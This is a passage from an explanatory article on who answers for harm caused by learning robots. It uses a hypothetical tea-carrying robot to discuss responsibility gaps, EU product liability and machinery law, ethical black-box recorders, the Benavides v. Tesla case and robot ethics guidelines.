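| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | Neither the owner nor the engineer can say why the robot cornered so fast |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify their decisions to the public | A council supplied the robot, and its private contractor will not disclose the test results |
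| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | An engineer regards spills as another team's concern |

Learning causes only part of this problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had already made it hard to find one person at fault, which writers on government call the problem of many hands. Trade secrets and outsourcing can also hide the reasons for a decision. A robot that ran entirely on handwritten rules could therefore leave the same gaps. The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explained the robot's speed might help the owner answer the neighbour, but it would not make the engineer care about spills.

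Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think it is sometimes acceptable for nobody to be to blame for harm. Bridges occasionally collapse through no one's fault, and people accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. In their view, the same applies to robots if the makers keep the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable. But they object that the proposal assumes a standard of reasonable care, while lawyers are still debating whether one can exist for learning systems as it does for bridges.

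### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Others doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology without leaving a gap. In 2022 Peter Königs challenged pessimists to say when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter. Königs was not convinced that such gaps would have very bad consequences or make a war unjust.

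Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which a machine or organisation did something for which blame is fitting, but there is no human to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting.

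This argument depends heavily on the word "fitting". A defender of the gap can avoid the word and say that a careless waiter would have been to blame for the scald, and that the neighbour has lost something now that a robot does the job. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and that nobody thinks there is a gap when a young child escapes blame. That is true, but people do not give young children jobs like carrying hot tea to visitors.

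They are more persuasive about why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. Some harms are simply accidents. In other cases, people overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but could have decided not to drive. Similarly, negligent engineers may be to blame when a self-driving car crashes.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for *control gaps* instead. A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The hot-drink robot cannot recognise moral reasons, but it can be built to stop for people as if it did. If it cannot stop in time for a person kneeling by the sofa, it has a control gap from the day of sale, even if it never scalds anyone. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps, for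 example through safety engineering or meaningful human control. Perhaps people should accept less risk from a robot than from a human, whose weaknesses they are more willing to forgive.

This approach lets engineers look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt, but it is less helpful to someone already injured. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how such victims can make sense of a harm for which nobody can justifiably be blamed. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that this debate partly repeats an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment should matter to a theory of responsibility.

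Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, divides the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty finding out who is to blame, while a control misalignment is a mismatch in how control is distributed. Researchers still disagree about responsibility gaps, and according to *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (2024), some who believe the gaps exist doubt that anything can fill them.

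### Who answers for the scald

Whether anyone is to blame for the neighbour's burnt arm depends on facts missing from the story so far. Suppose tests had shown that the detector often missed people near the floor, and the maker's managers released the robot without a warning. They would be to blame because they knew about the danger and could have reduced it, even though they could not have predicted the neighbour or the glove.

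If the maker warned owners to use a cup with a lid when they had visitors, and the owner forgot, she bears some of the blame, provided the warning was clear and she was able to follow it. Sparrow's point that a disclosed weakness becomes the user's responsibility is somewhat persuasive here, but less so if the maker expected people to forget or could easily have designed a tray that held only cups with lids.

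The fault could also lie in how the robot learned. Somebody decided to let praise change its speed and not to test the result, even though nobody chose to make it take the corner faster. If careful engineers would have limited its cornering speed while it carried an open mug, the people who made those decisions are indirectly to blame.

Finally, everyone may have taken reasonable care. The detector was among the best available, the maker tested the learned changes, and the neighbour was unlucky. Then nobody is to blame, and it would be wrong to punish the owner or an engineer to make the neighbour feel better. But Baum and colleagues argue that people may have to answer for a harm without being at fault. The neighbour had not agreed to the risk, and the tea was not for him, so the maker still owes him an explanation of what happened, why it considered the risk acceptable and what it will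 change.

Even in this version, Porter's question about the robot's purpose is awkward for the maker. The owner needed help with her tea, but a cup with a lid would have put her visitors at much less risk. Unless there was a good reason to allow open mugs, the scald was not just bad luck.

To find out which version is true, someone has to know what the detector registered, how fast the robot was moving and when it learned to move that fast. The robot's weights may have changed again since the accident. Even if somebody was to blame, the neighbour may never find out who without a record.

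## Liability, safety law and the records an investigation needs

The law can make someone compensate the neighbour for his burnt arm even if nobody finds out who was to blame. Under fault liability, he has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the burn. Under strict liability, the maker pays even if it was careful, provided another condition holds, usually that the product was defective. Marino and Tamburrini point to older examples of people held responsible without blame, such as pet owners, and factory owners whose workers cause damage.

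Besides the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, there is an economic reason to make producers pay. In the earlier example, 10,000 robots caused about 15 scalds a year. If an average scald costs its victim €20,000, the total is €300,000 a year, or €30 per robot. Without compensation, 15 people lose €20,000 each. Under strict liability, the maker can add the cost to the price, spreading it over all buyers. The maker also has a reason to prevent scalds. A €10 tray that holds only cups with lids and prevents half the scalds would save the maker €15 per robot every year in compensation. Under a fault rule, the maker would pay for leaving out the tray only if victims could prove that this was careless.

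A drawback of strict liability is that the maker also pays for harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. If the cost is large or hard to predict, the maker may stop selling the robot, and some people who need its help will go without.

A payment also does not establish who was to blame or what happened, and a quick settlement can keep the facts out of court. After Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, the public learned what the software had done mainly because the NTSB investigated.

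Marino and Tamburrini want computer scientists and their professional bodies to help shape liability rules by assessing the risks and benefits of learning robots. They think other groups must take part too, because good rules depend on who benefits from the robots and whether access to them is fair.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and robots that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

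Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, so the neighbour need not have bought the robot. He has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will therefore have to decide how safe a tea-carrying robot should be, considering the needs of its intended users.

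They must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can send updates has this control. If the hot-drink robot learned to corner too fast in its fourth month, its maker probably cannot defend itself by saying the robot was safe when it left the factory.

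Another defence is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence covers much less than the unpredictability that is said to create a responsibility gap. For example, it would not cover the detector's tendency to miss people near the floor if ordinary tests could have revealed that tendency. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions.

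The maker holds most of the evidence. Once the neighbour has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence consists of millions of sensor readings.

The court must presume that the robot was defective if any of these conditions holds:

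- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot does not meet a mandatory safety requirement that protects against this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, but a defect is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. The last one will probably matter most for learned policies, because an expert can often show that a policy behaves badly without being able to show why. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker has. The directive does not require robots to record anything, so a maker that stores no data has none to disclose.

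If the owner forgot a clear instruction to use a lid, the maker would still owe the neighbour full compensation for a defect, because a third person's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability. If the owner ignored the instruction and scalded herself, a court could reduce her own claim.

American law, which leaves product liability mostly to the states, divides the cost differently. In Florida, for example, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and a defendant generally pays only its own share. Juries can also award punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, while the European directive provides only for compensation.

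### Safety law for machines that learn

Safety law sets conditions that a robot must meet before it goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and will cover most factory and warehouse robots. It may not cover the hot-drink robot, because it excludes household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment.

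The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping for people, an outside body has to assess it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a detector with frozen weights counts.

Under the regulation, a self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. A robot that taught itself to take corners dangerously fast would probably break this rule, even if it never exceeded its speed cap. Because people are poor at supervising machines, designers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and they may use an emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards.

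The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The system must also be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not perform a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The hot-drink robot's person detector clearly meets this definition, and its motion policy probably does too.

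The same regulation exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains the exemption for manufacturers.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market from then on |
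| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027), and by the same date the matching rules for machinery |

The requirements that the Commission must match include human oversight, logging and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Leaving it out looks like a mistake, given how poorly Uber supervised its operators before the Tempe crash. Ordinary workplace safety law may cover part of what is missing.

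The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on the decisions of their safety software, but these records may be of little use to an injured person. Makers keep them "exclusively" to show authorities that the machine complies, and it is unclear whether a court could order makers to disclose them in a compensation claim. Makers need to keep the data for only one year. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone who goes to a lawyer fourteen months after an injury could find that the maker has lawfully deleted the best evidence.

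### A black box for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that robots carry a similar recorder, which they called an ethical black box. EURON and ETHICBOTS had called for recorders for robots about a decade earlier.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the hot-drink robot. A robot that fetches drinks for an elderly woman should also call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about, having called nobody. Her family would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the maker might not have the tools to find out. In Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2*, Winfield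 argues that investigating such accidents without a recorder is more or less impossible. That seems too strong, since witnesses and physical traces can provide a lot of evidence, though very little about what a detector registered.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) presents a draft standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Every entry has a date, a time and a checksum (a number that helps reveal whether the entry has changed). When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones.

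The draft has fields for camera images, sound, other sensor readings, motor commands, actual motor positions, typed instructions, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them, but all of these fields are optional. A recorder could comply by storing little more than the time and the names of the robot, its maker and a responsible person.

The draft also suits robots with fixed software better than robots that learn. The software version is optional and belongs in a single entry about the robot as a whole, which cannot show how the version changed over several months. A learning robot needs a fuller record:

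- **Sensor data:** camera images and distance readings, together with what the detector made of them, such as a confidence of 0.41 that a shape is a person.
- **Software:** the exact weights and settings in use, including the detector's threshold, and the time of every change.
- **Chosen action:** the command from the learned policy, any command that a safety monitor put in its place, and what the motors actually did.
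- **Human commands:** orders, changes to permissions, and feedback such as praise.
- **Overrides:** every use of the stop button and every remote intervention, with the identity of whoever made it, if known.

Storage need not be a serious obstacle. Suppose the robot makes four five-minute trips a day and, during each trip, saves 2 megabytes of images and 10 kilobytes of other data per second. That comes to 2.4 gigabytes of images and 12 megabytes of other data a day. With 60 gigabytes for images and 4 for everything else, it could keep the images for 25 days and the other data for about eleven months. After a collision or spill, it should lock the relevant entries so that later trips do not overwrite them.

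Privacy is a harder problem, because the recorder keeps pictures of a woman's living room and of guests who never agreed to be recorded. It helps to delete images soon after they are taken and to encrypt the record so that it can be opened only after an accident.

### What the record cannot explain

The draft standard's field for a decision and its reason works well for a robot with handwritten rules, which can record "stopped because the bumper was pressed". A learned policy may not produce a reason that can be recorded. Some robots can explain their decisions in words, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the movement.

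Investigators who have the original weights and images can still experiment. They might edit the neighbour's picture so that he is standing instead of kneeling, or wearing a lighter jumper, and run the detector again. If its confidence rises from 0.22 to 0.90 when he stands, his posture clearly affected the result. That would help engineers choose new training images, but it would not fully explain what the network had learned about posture.

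Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, treat how to investigate a disastrous AI decision as an unsolved problem. They add that the usual methods of verifying software assume the software does not learn. Investigators of a robot that changes every night would therefore need a copy of each night's weights, or at least a way to rebuild them.

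A recorder can show that the detector's threshold was 0.5, but investigators need emails, test reports and interviews to learn why an engineer chose that number and whether a manager knew about the risk. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which one volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that supports the upper body, and others played witnesses. Volunteer investigators interviewed them and compared their accounts with the recorder's data.

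### Reconstructing the scald

Suppose the neighbour complains two weeks after the accident. He remembers the robot shooting round the corner, while the owner thinks it moved as usual. A technician puts a dummy beside the sofa and asks the robot for a cup of tea. The robot takes the corner at 0.7 m/s and stops in time, but its weights have changed since the accident, so the test proves little. The table compares what investigators could establish with and without a record. All the readings are invented.

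| Question | Without a record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the robot moving? | Two people disagree | 0.85 m/s |
| Did it detect the neighbour? | Late, judging by the hard braking | Confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.41 to 0.63; it passed the threshold of 0.5 half a second before the spill |
| When did it learn to corner so fast? | Unknown | Its speed there rose from 0.5 m/s over four months, mostly after praise |
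| Did anyone intervene? | The owner says not | Nobody pressed the stop button |
| Did it warn the owner to use a lid? | She does not remember | The tablet showed a warning in the first week and never again |
| Did the maker know about the weakness? | Only its files can show this | Only its files can show this |

Investigators can use these readings to test explanations. At 0.85 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needed about 0.44 m to stop, and the hard braking spilled the tea. At its original 0.5 m/s, it could have stopped in the same distance while braking less than a quarter as hard. The detector's confidence had reached 0.41 about 0.3 seconds before it passed the 0.5 threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would have reacted that much earlier and could have braked less than half as hard.

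The neighbour might get compensation without any of this. A court could accept that a robot has obviously malfunctioned if it throws hot tea over a visitor, or that a defect is likely but too difficult to prove. But the maker would not know whether to change the threshold, limit the cornering speed or stop the robot from learning from praise, and its other 9,999 robots might be learning the same habit.

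Safety investigators work differently from lawyers because they want to prevent the next accident. Under Winfield and colleagues' framework for robot accidents, they establish what happened, then why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. In aviation, investigators may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or support lawsuits, because witnesses talk more openly if their words cannot be used against them. For robots, a reasonable compromise would be to protect what people tell safety investigators but give the injured person the machine's data, so that he does not have to rely on the company he is suing to tell him what its robot did.

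### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida court case shows how much can depend on such data. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

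Tesla blamed McGee alone. It argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that he had accepted responsibility from the start. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

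The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million. Under the new European directive, a maker whose defective product helped cause such a crash would owe the victims the whole amount, because the driver's mistake would not reduce its liability. The maker might then try to recover part of the money from the driver. The victims would receive no punitive damages under the directive, and European courts usually award much smaller sums for injuries.

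The jury concluded that a driver's inattention does not excuse everyone else. McGee was plainly careless, but Tesla had chosen where drivers could use Autopilot and how closely the car checked that they were watching the road. The Tempe criminal case dealt only with the operator's lapse.

The verdict may be overturned. Tesla asked the judge to throw it out (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025), but she refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed separate briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. According to that page, the coalition objected to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The second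 objection matters for learning robots because almost no safety feature is standard when a product is new.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing the car's data and video from the seconds before the crash, and an expert they hired recovered the missing material. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the evidence was there. Even if that is true, the victims needed a specialist to obtain a record of their own accident. A household robot that sends its recordings to its maker and keeps no copy would put its owner and her neighbour in the same position. Makers could avoid this by leaving a sealed copy in the robot, or by sending one to an independent body that would release it to both sides after an accident.

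## What robot ethics bodies recommend

The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) recommends several measures for keeping learning robots under control, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Researchers, standards bodies and the European Parliament have since produced their own guidance, but none of these recommendations are legally binding on robot makers.

### The European projects of 2005 to 2008

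The roadmap grew out of almost a week of discussions in Genoa in early 2006, and more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed. It covers the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not any ethics that engineers might program into the machines. Veruggio wrote that it could not be a declaration of principles, because the group in Genoa was not an official committee with the right to issue one.

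Veruggio expected robots to learn from experience, including from the effects of their own actions, and thought that designers would therefore be unable to predict some of their behaviour. The roadmap recommends that standards committees study possible international rules for commercial robots in five areas:

- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
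- **Security:** hardware and software keys should prevent improper or illegal use.
- **Traceability:** a recorder should document what the robot does.
- **Identification:** robots should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords should protect sensitive data.

These recommendations are in the chapter on humanoids. The chapter on household robots lists unpredictable learned behaviour and unclear liability as problems, but none of its recommendations deals specifically with learning. It recommends only updated safety and security standards, privacy legislation and attention to the mental health of lonely people who live with the robots.

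The safety recommendation is also hard to apply, because nobody can guarantee that the hot-drink robot's detector will find everyone. Its owner would therefore always need the power to limit the robot. The maker can provide that power, but the owner still has to know when to use it. The maker could help by specifying when, for example by telling her to limit the robot to 0.3 m/s whenever she has visitors.

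The ETHICBOTS researchers worked from particular cases, which Weber, Capurro and colleagues collected in *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (2008). The same ten authors wrote a companion report for policymakers, *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (2008). They had few models to follow. Nagenborg and colleagues had found that very few ethical regulations dealt explicitly with robots, although many general ones might apply.

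### Precaution and learning robots

EURON's roadmap also advises professionals who work with sensitive technologies to apply the precautionary principle. Veruggio quotes the 1998 Wingspread Statement's version, which calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

Suppose the maker of the hot-drink robot learns that 40 of its 10,000 robots have started to take corners faster after their owners praised them. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody has shown that faster cornering causes spills. Under the precautionary principle, the maker should not wait for proof. It could cap the cornering speed for a few weeks while it runs tests, and remove the cap if the tests find no danger. The principle is most useful in cases like this, where the precaution does little harm and is easy to undo, and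 someone could be scalded before the evidence arrives.

A stricter version would forbid selling a robot until its maker had shown it was safe. A robot that learned every night could never meet this requirement, because each change to its weights would restart the count of trips without a failure.

Keeping the robot off the market also has risks. Suppose 10,000 elderly people each carry four hot drinks a day and scald themselves once in 50,000 trips, or about 292 times a year in total. If the robot would cause only one scald in a million trips, or about 15 a year, waiting three years for proof would lead to more than 800 extra scalds. But if its true rate were one in 10,000, releasing it to everyone would cause about 1,460 scalds in the first year. The maker doesn't know which rate is right, and the precautionary principle can't settle the matter because either choice threatens somebody's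 health.

A middle course is usually sensible. The maker could start with a few homes, lidded cups, a low speed and frozen weights, and relax these limits as evidence comes in. Veruggio quotes Guglielmo Tamburrini, one of the ETHICBOTS authors, as saying that precaution "should not produce paralysis of science and technology". Even freezing the weights has a drawback, because the robot then cannot learn to give more room to an owner who has started using a walking frame.

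### The British principles of 2010

In September 2010, two British research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), held a meeting on how to introduce robots into society. Participants included engineers, lawyers, social scientists and people from the arts. The meeting led to five principles, which went online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The paper presents them as a living document to inform debate, not as hard-and-fast laws.

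The group started from the three laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues rejected these laws as a model because they address robots, while real laws must address the people who design and use robots. Robin Murphy and David Woods had already rewritten the three laws in 2009. In their version, which Robohub reproduces, people may deploy a robot only if the robot and its human co-workers together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The robot may protect itself only if it can still hand over control smoothly. Uber's software would have failed this test, because it handed over control 0.02 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

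The British principles treat robots as tools and products, so one or more people are always legally and morally responsible if a robot breaks the law. Boden and colleagues say that designers may have to think ahead because a robot can learn and adapt. Users can also make it do things its designers did not foresee, and an owner may have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. They cite off-switches as one way designers can respect people's rights. They also deleted a phrase that would have let makers and owners build "self defence" into robots to deter thieves and vandals. That seems wise, since a robot that can give a thief an electric shock could also shock somebody trying to stop the robot.

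The principles state that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, though they do not call for a recorder. Boden and colleagues thought robots should be treated more like cars than like pets. When the group drafted the principles, Britain had an official register of who was responsible for each car, but dog and cat owners did not have to register. One option was a register, perhaps only for robots in places such as streets and hospitals, where ownership is unclear. Another was an online licence naming the maker and the person who acquired the robot.

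A register shows who is responsible for a robot, and a recorder helps explain why the robot acted as it did. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may have seen what happened but need the register to find out whom to ask for compensation. If a robot scalds a neighbour who already knows its owner, the recorder's data could help show why it was moving so fast. Alan Winfield, who helped write the principles, proposed such a recorder, the ethical black box, in 2017.

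Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* why the group insisted on human responsibility. The academics at the meeting showed striking agreement that the greatest moral hazards were robots' charisma and many people's eagerness to identify with them. Companies and governments could exploit this by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives. Elish described operators taking the blame for a system's failures, while Bryson feared that robots would be blamed instead, which would protect the company equally well.

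Boddington (2016) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that the principles need more detail. If people are responsible and robots are not, each robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with one that cannot be responsible. A human carer who spills tea can apologise and explain. If a robot spills the tea, "humans are responsible" does not specify whether the designer, the care service or the owner should apologise and explain. Boddington also wants safety to cover how people use robots on site as well as how companies make them.

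### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to propose a law, but did not itself put any duties on makers. An annex contains a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

The Parliament considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", which cannot sensibly mean that somebody approves every movement. The annex more practically calls for kill switches, an ethics committee's approval before researchers test a robot in a real environment, and robots that can identify which of their actions they can undo and how. The last idea suggests that a home robot may risk putting a mug on the wrong table without asking, but should ask before it throws away a pile of letters.

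The Parliament wanted advanced robots to have a black box that stores every transaction, including the logic behind decisions. It also wanted it to always be possible to put an AI system's computations into a form that people can understand. Engineers cannot yet do this reliably for a large neural network, so the maker of a robot that uses one could record its transactions but could not fully meet either demand.

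Members of Parliament also accepted much of Matthias's argument about learning machines. They thought that robots with "a certain degree of unpredictability" would cause damage that existing liability rules could not deal with. They suggested that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. They added that courts should not confuse skills someone taught the robot with skills it learned by itself.

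This suggestion works badly in the scald case. If the owner's praise counts as training, four months of it would make her more responsible, though she only wanted her tea hot. If the fast cornering counts as something the robot learned by itself, the rule does not identify anyone as responsible. The maker chose to let praise change the robot's speed, and could have set a limit. Responsibility should depend at least as much on who could restrict the learning as on who did the teaching.

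### Robots as legal persons

The resolution's most controversial idea was a legal status for robots. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider six options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they cause. The resolution did not declare robots to be persons, and it put responsibility on a human "at least at the present stage".

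Legal personality does not require a mind, since companies are legal persons and can own property, sign contracts and be sued. If the hot-drink robot had this status and its own fund, its victims could claim from the fund without first working out whether the maker, the owner or a software supplier was at fault. The fund would still be available if the maker went bankrupt.

But a robot earns nothing, so people would have to pay into its fund. Compulsory insurance could provide the same money without making the robot a person. The bigger danger is that the fund would replace the maker's own liability. Suppose a robot starts a kitchen fire that causes €200,000 of damage, and its fund holds €50,000. If only the robot is liable, the owner of the flat loses €150,000. The maker also has less reason to prevent the next fire. (The Parliament wanted no such reduction for injuries to people, but one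 of its six options would have limited the liability of makers and owners who paid into a fund.)

The comparison with companies is also limited, because a company that has to pay damages has managers who can change how it works, while a robot cannot decide to be more careful when the fund that covers its damages runs low. Boden and colleagues rule out making a robot pay damages, since in their view a robot is never legally responsible for anything.

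In April 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter urging the European Commission to reject legal personality for robots. The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, concluding that AI systems did not need legal personality. The Product Liability Directive instead makes companies liable, including for some defects that a product develops by learning after it is sold.

### UNESCO's commission

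A working group of UNESCO's ethics commission, COMEST, wrote in a preliminary draft that one should not rule out future robots having feelings and therefore moral status. Moral status would give people duties towards robots, but it would not imply that robots should pay for accidents. Young children, for example, have moral status but are not expected to pay compensation.

COMEST is an advisory body whose 18 members come from scientific, philosophical, religious and political backgrounds, according to Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*. Its final report, published in 2017, distinguishes "deterministic" robots from "cognitive" ones, which learn from experience and so become unpredictable. The report offers an ethical framework that could apply to anything from engineers' codes of conduct to international treaties.

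This division is a useful warning but a poor way to classify real robots. A robot vacuum cleaner whose detector no longer learns gives the same output whenever it gets exactly the same image, so it is strictly deterministic. But its behaviour still comes from training data, and its maker may not be able to predict what it will do in a dark hallway.

COMEST took up robotics after an initiative from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* explains that the commission recommended a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons. The British principles are more permissive and allow robots designed to kill where national security requires it. EURON's roadmap is even further from a ban. It recommends public debate and lists as a possible benefit that robot soldiers would be unemotional and potentially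 more ethical than humans, as Arkin and colleagues also argued.

### Guidance from standards bodies

Standards bodies have tried to turn general principles into a working method. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) describes the current edition of BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016. The guide recommends that designers and managers, its main readers, look for ethical hazards, which include psychological and social harm as well as physical harm, and then remove or reduce the risks. The 2023 revision updated the parts that help users identify these risks.

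For the hot-drink robot, such an assessment might cover more than scalds. A designer could ask whether the owner will stop walking to the kitchen, or whether her daughter will visit less often because the robot now brings the tea. A safety engineer would have no reason to record either risk, because the robot would be working perfectly.

BS 8611 gives guidance but no pass-or-fail criteria. It costs £232 at full price, which is a small expense for a manufacturer but may well deter an owner who wants to know what her robot's designers should have considered.

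IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019, with contributions from more than 250 experts. One of its principles is that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. IEEE has since turned this principle into a transparency standard, which covers how well a robot can answer the question "Why did you do that?" A robot's explanation of a decision made by a learned policy can be misleading, so testers need to check it against the robot's records.

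Guidance specifically for humanoids is recent. In guidelines published in July 2024, a group of organisations in Shanghai asked makers to ensure that humanoids do not threaten people's safety and that they protect human dignity. The group also called for risk warnings, emergency response systems and user training. In 2025 an IEEE study group recommended work on standards for classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and governing how they interact with people. Both sets of recommendations are more practical than the World Robot Declaration, which was issued in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2004 and is reproduced in EURON's roadmap. The declaration contains predictions that robots will be partners that help people physically and psychologically and contribute to a peaceful society, but nothing about who will control them.

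### The Dagstuhl road map

In September 2023, philosophers, engineers, roboticists and people from industry met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues reported in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that there was no agreed route to responsible robotics, and sometimes little agreement on what responsibility meant. The group published its conclusions two years later in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025). The paper has 31 authors, including Pericle Salvini, who had also worked on the ETHICBOTS reports. They do not represent any government or standards body, and they acknowledge that they come mostly from rich Western countries and do not cover the law.

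Robot ethics bodies cover what happens after a robot leaves the factory in more detail than the earlier documents. They divide its life into design, preparation for use, updates, operation and maintenance, and want decisions and changes in every phase to be traceable to a specific person. Before release, an independent organisation should inspect the prototype, review its software and test it under normal and abnormal conditions. Makers should also decide whether only they may modify the robot later, or whether other companies or the owner may too. Somebody should answer for each later change to the hardware or software, and others should be able to verify changes to remote software.

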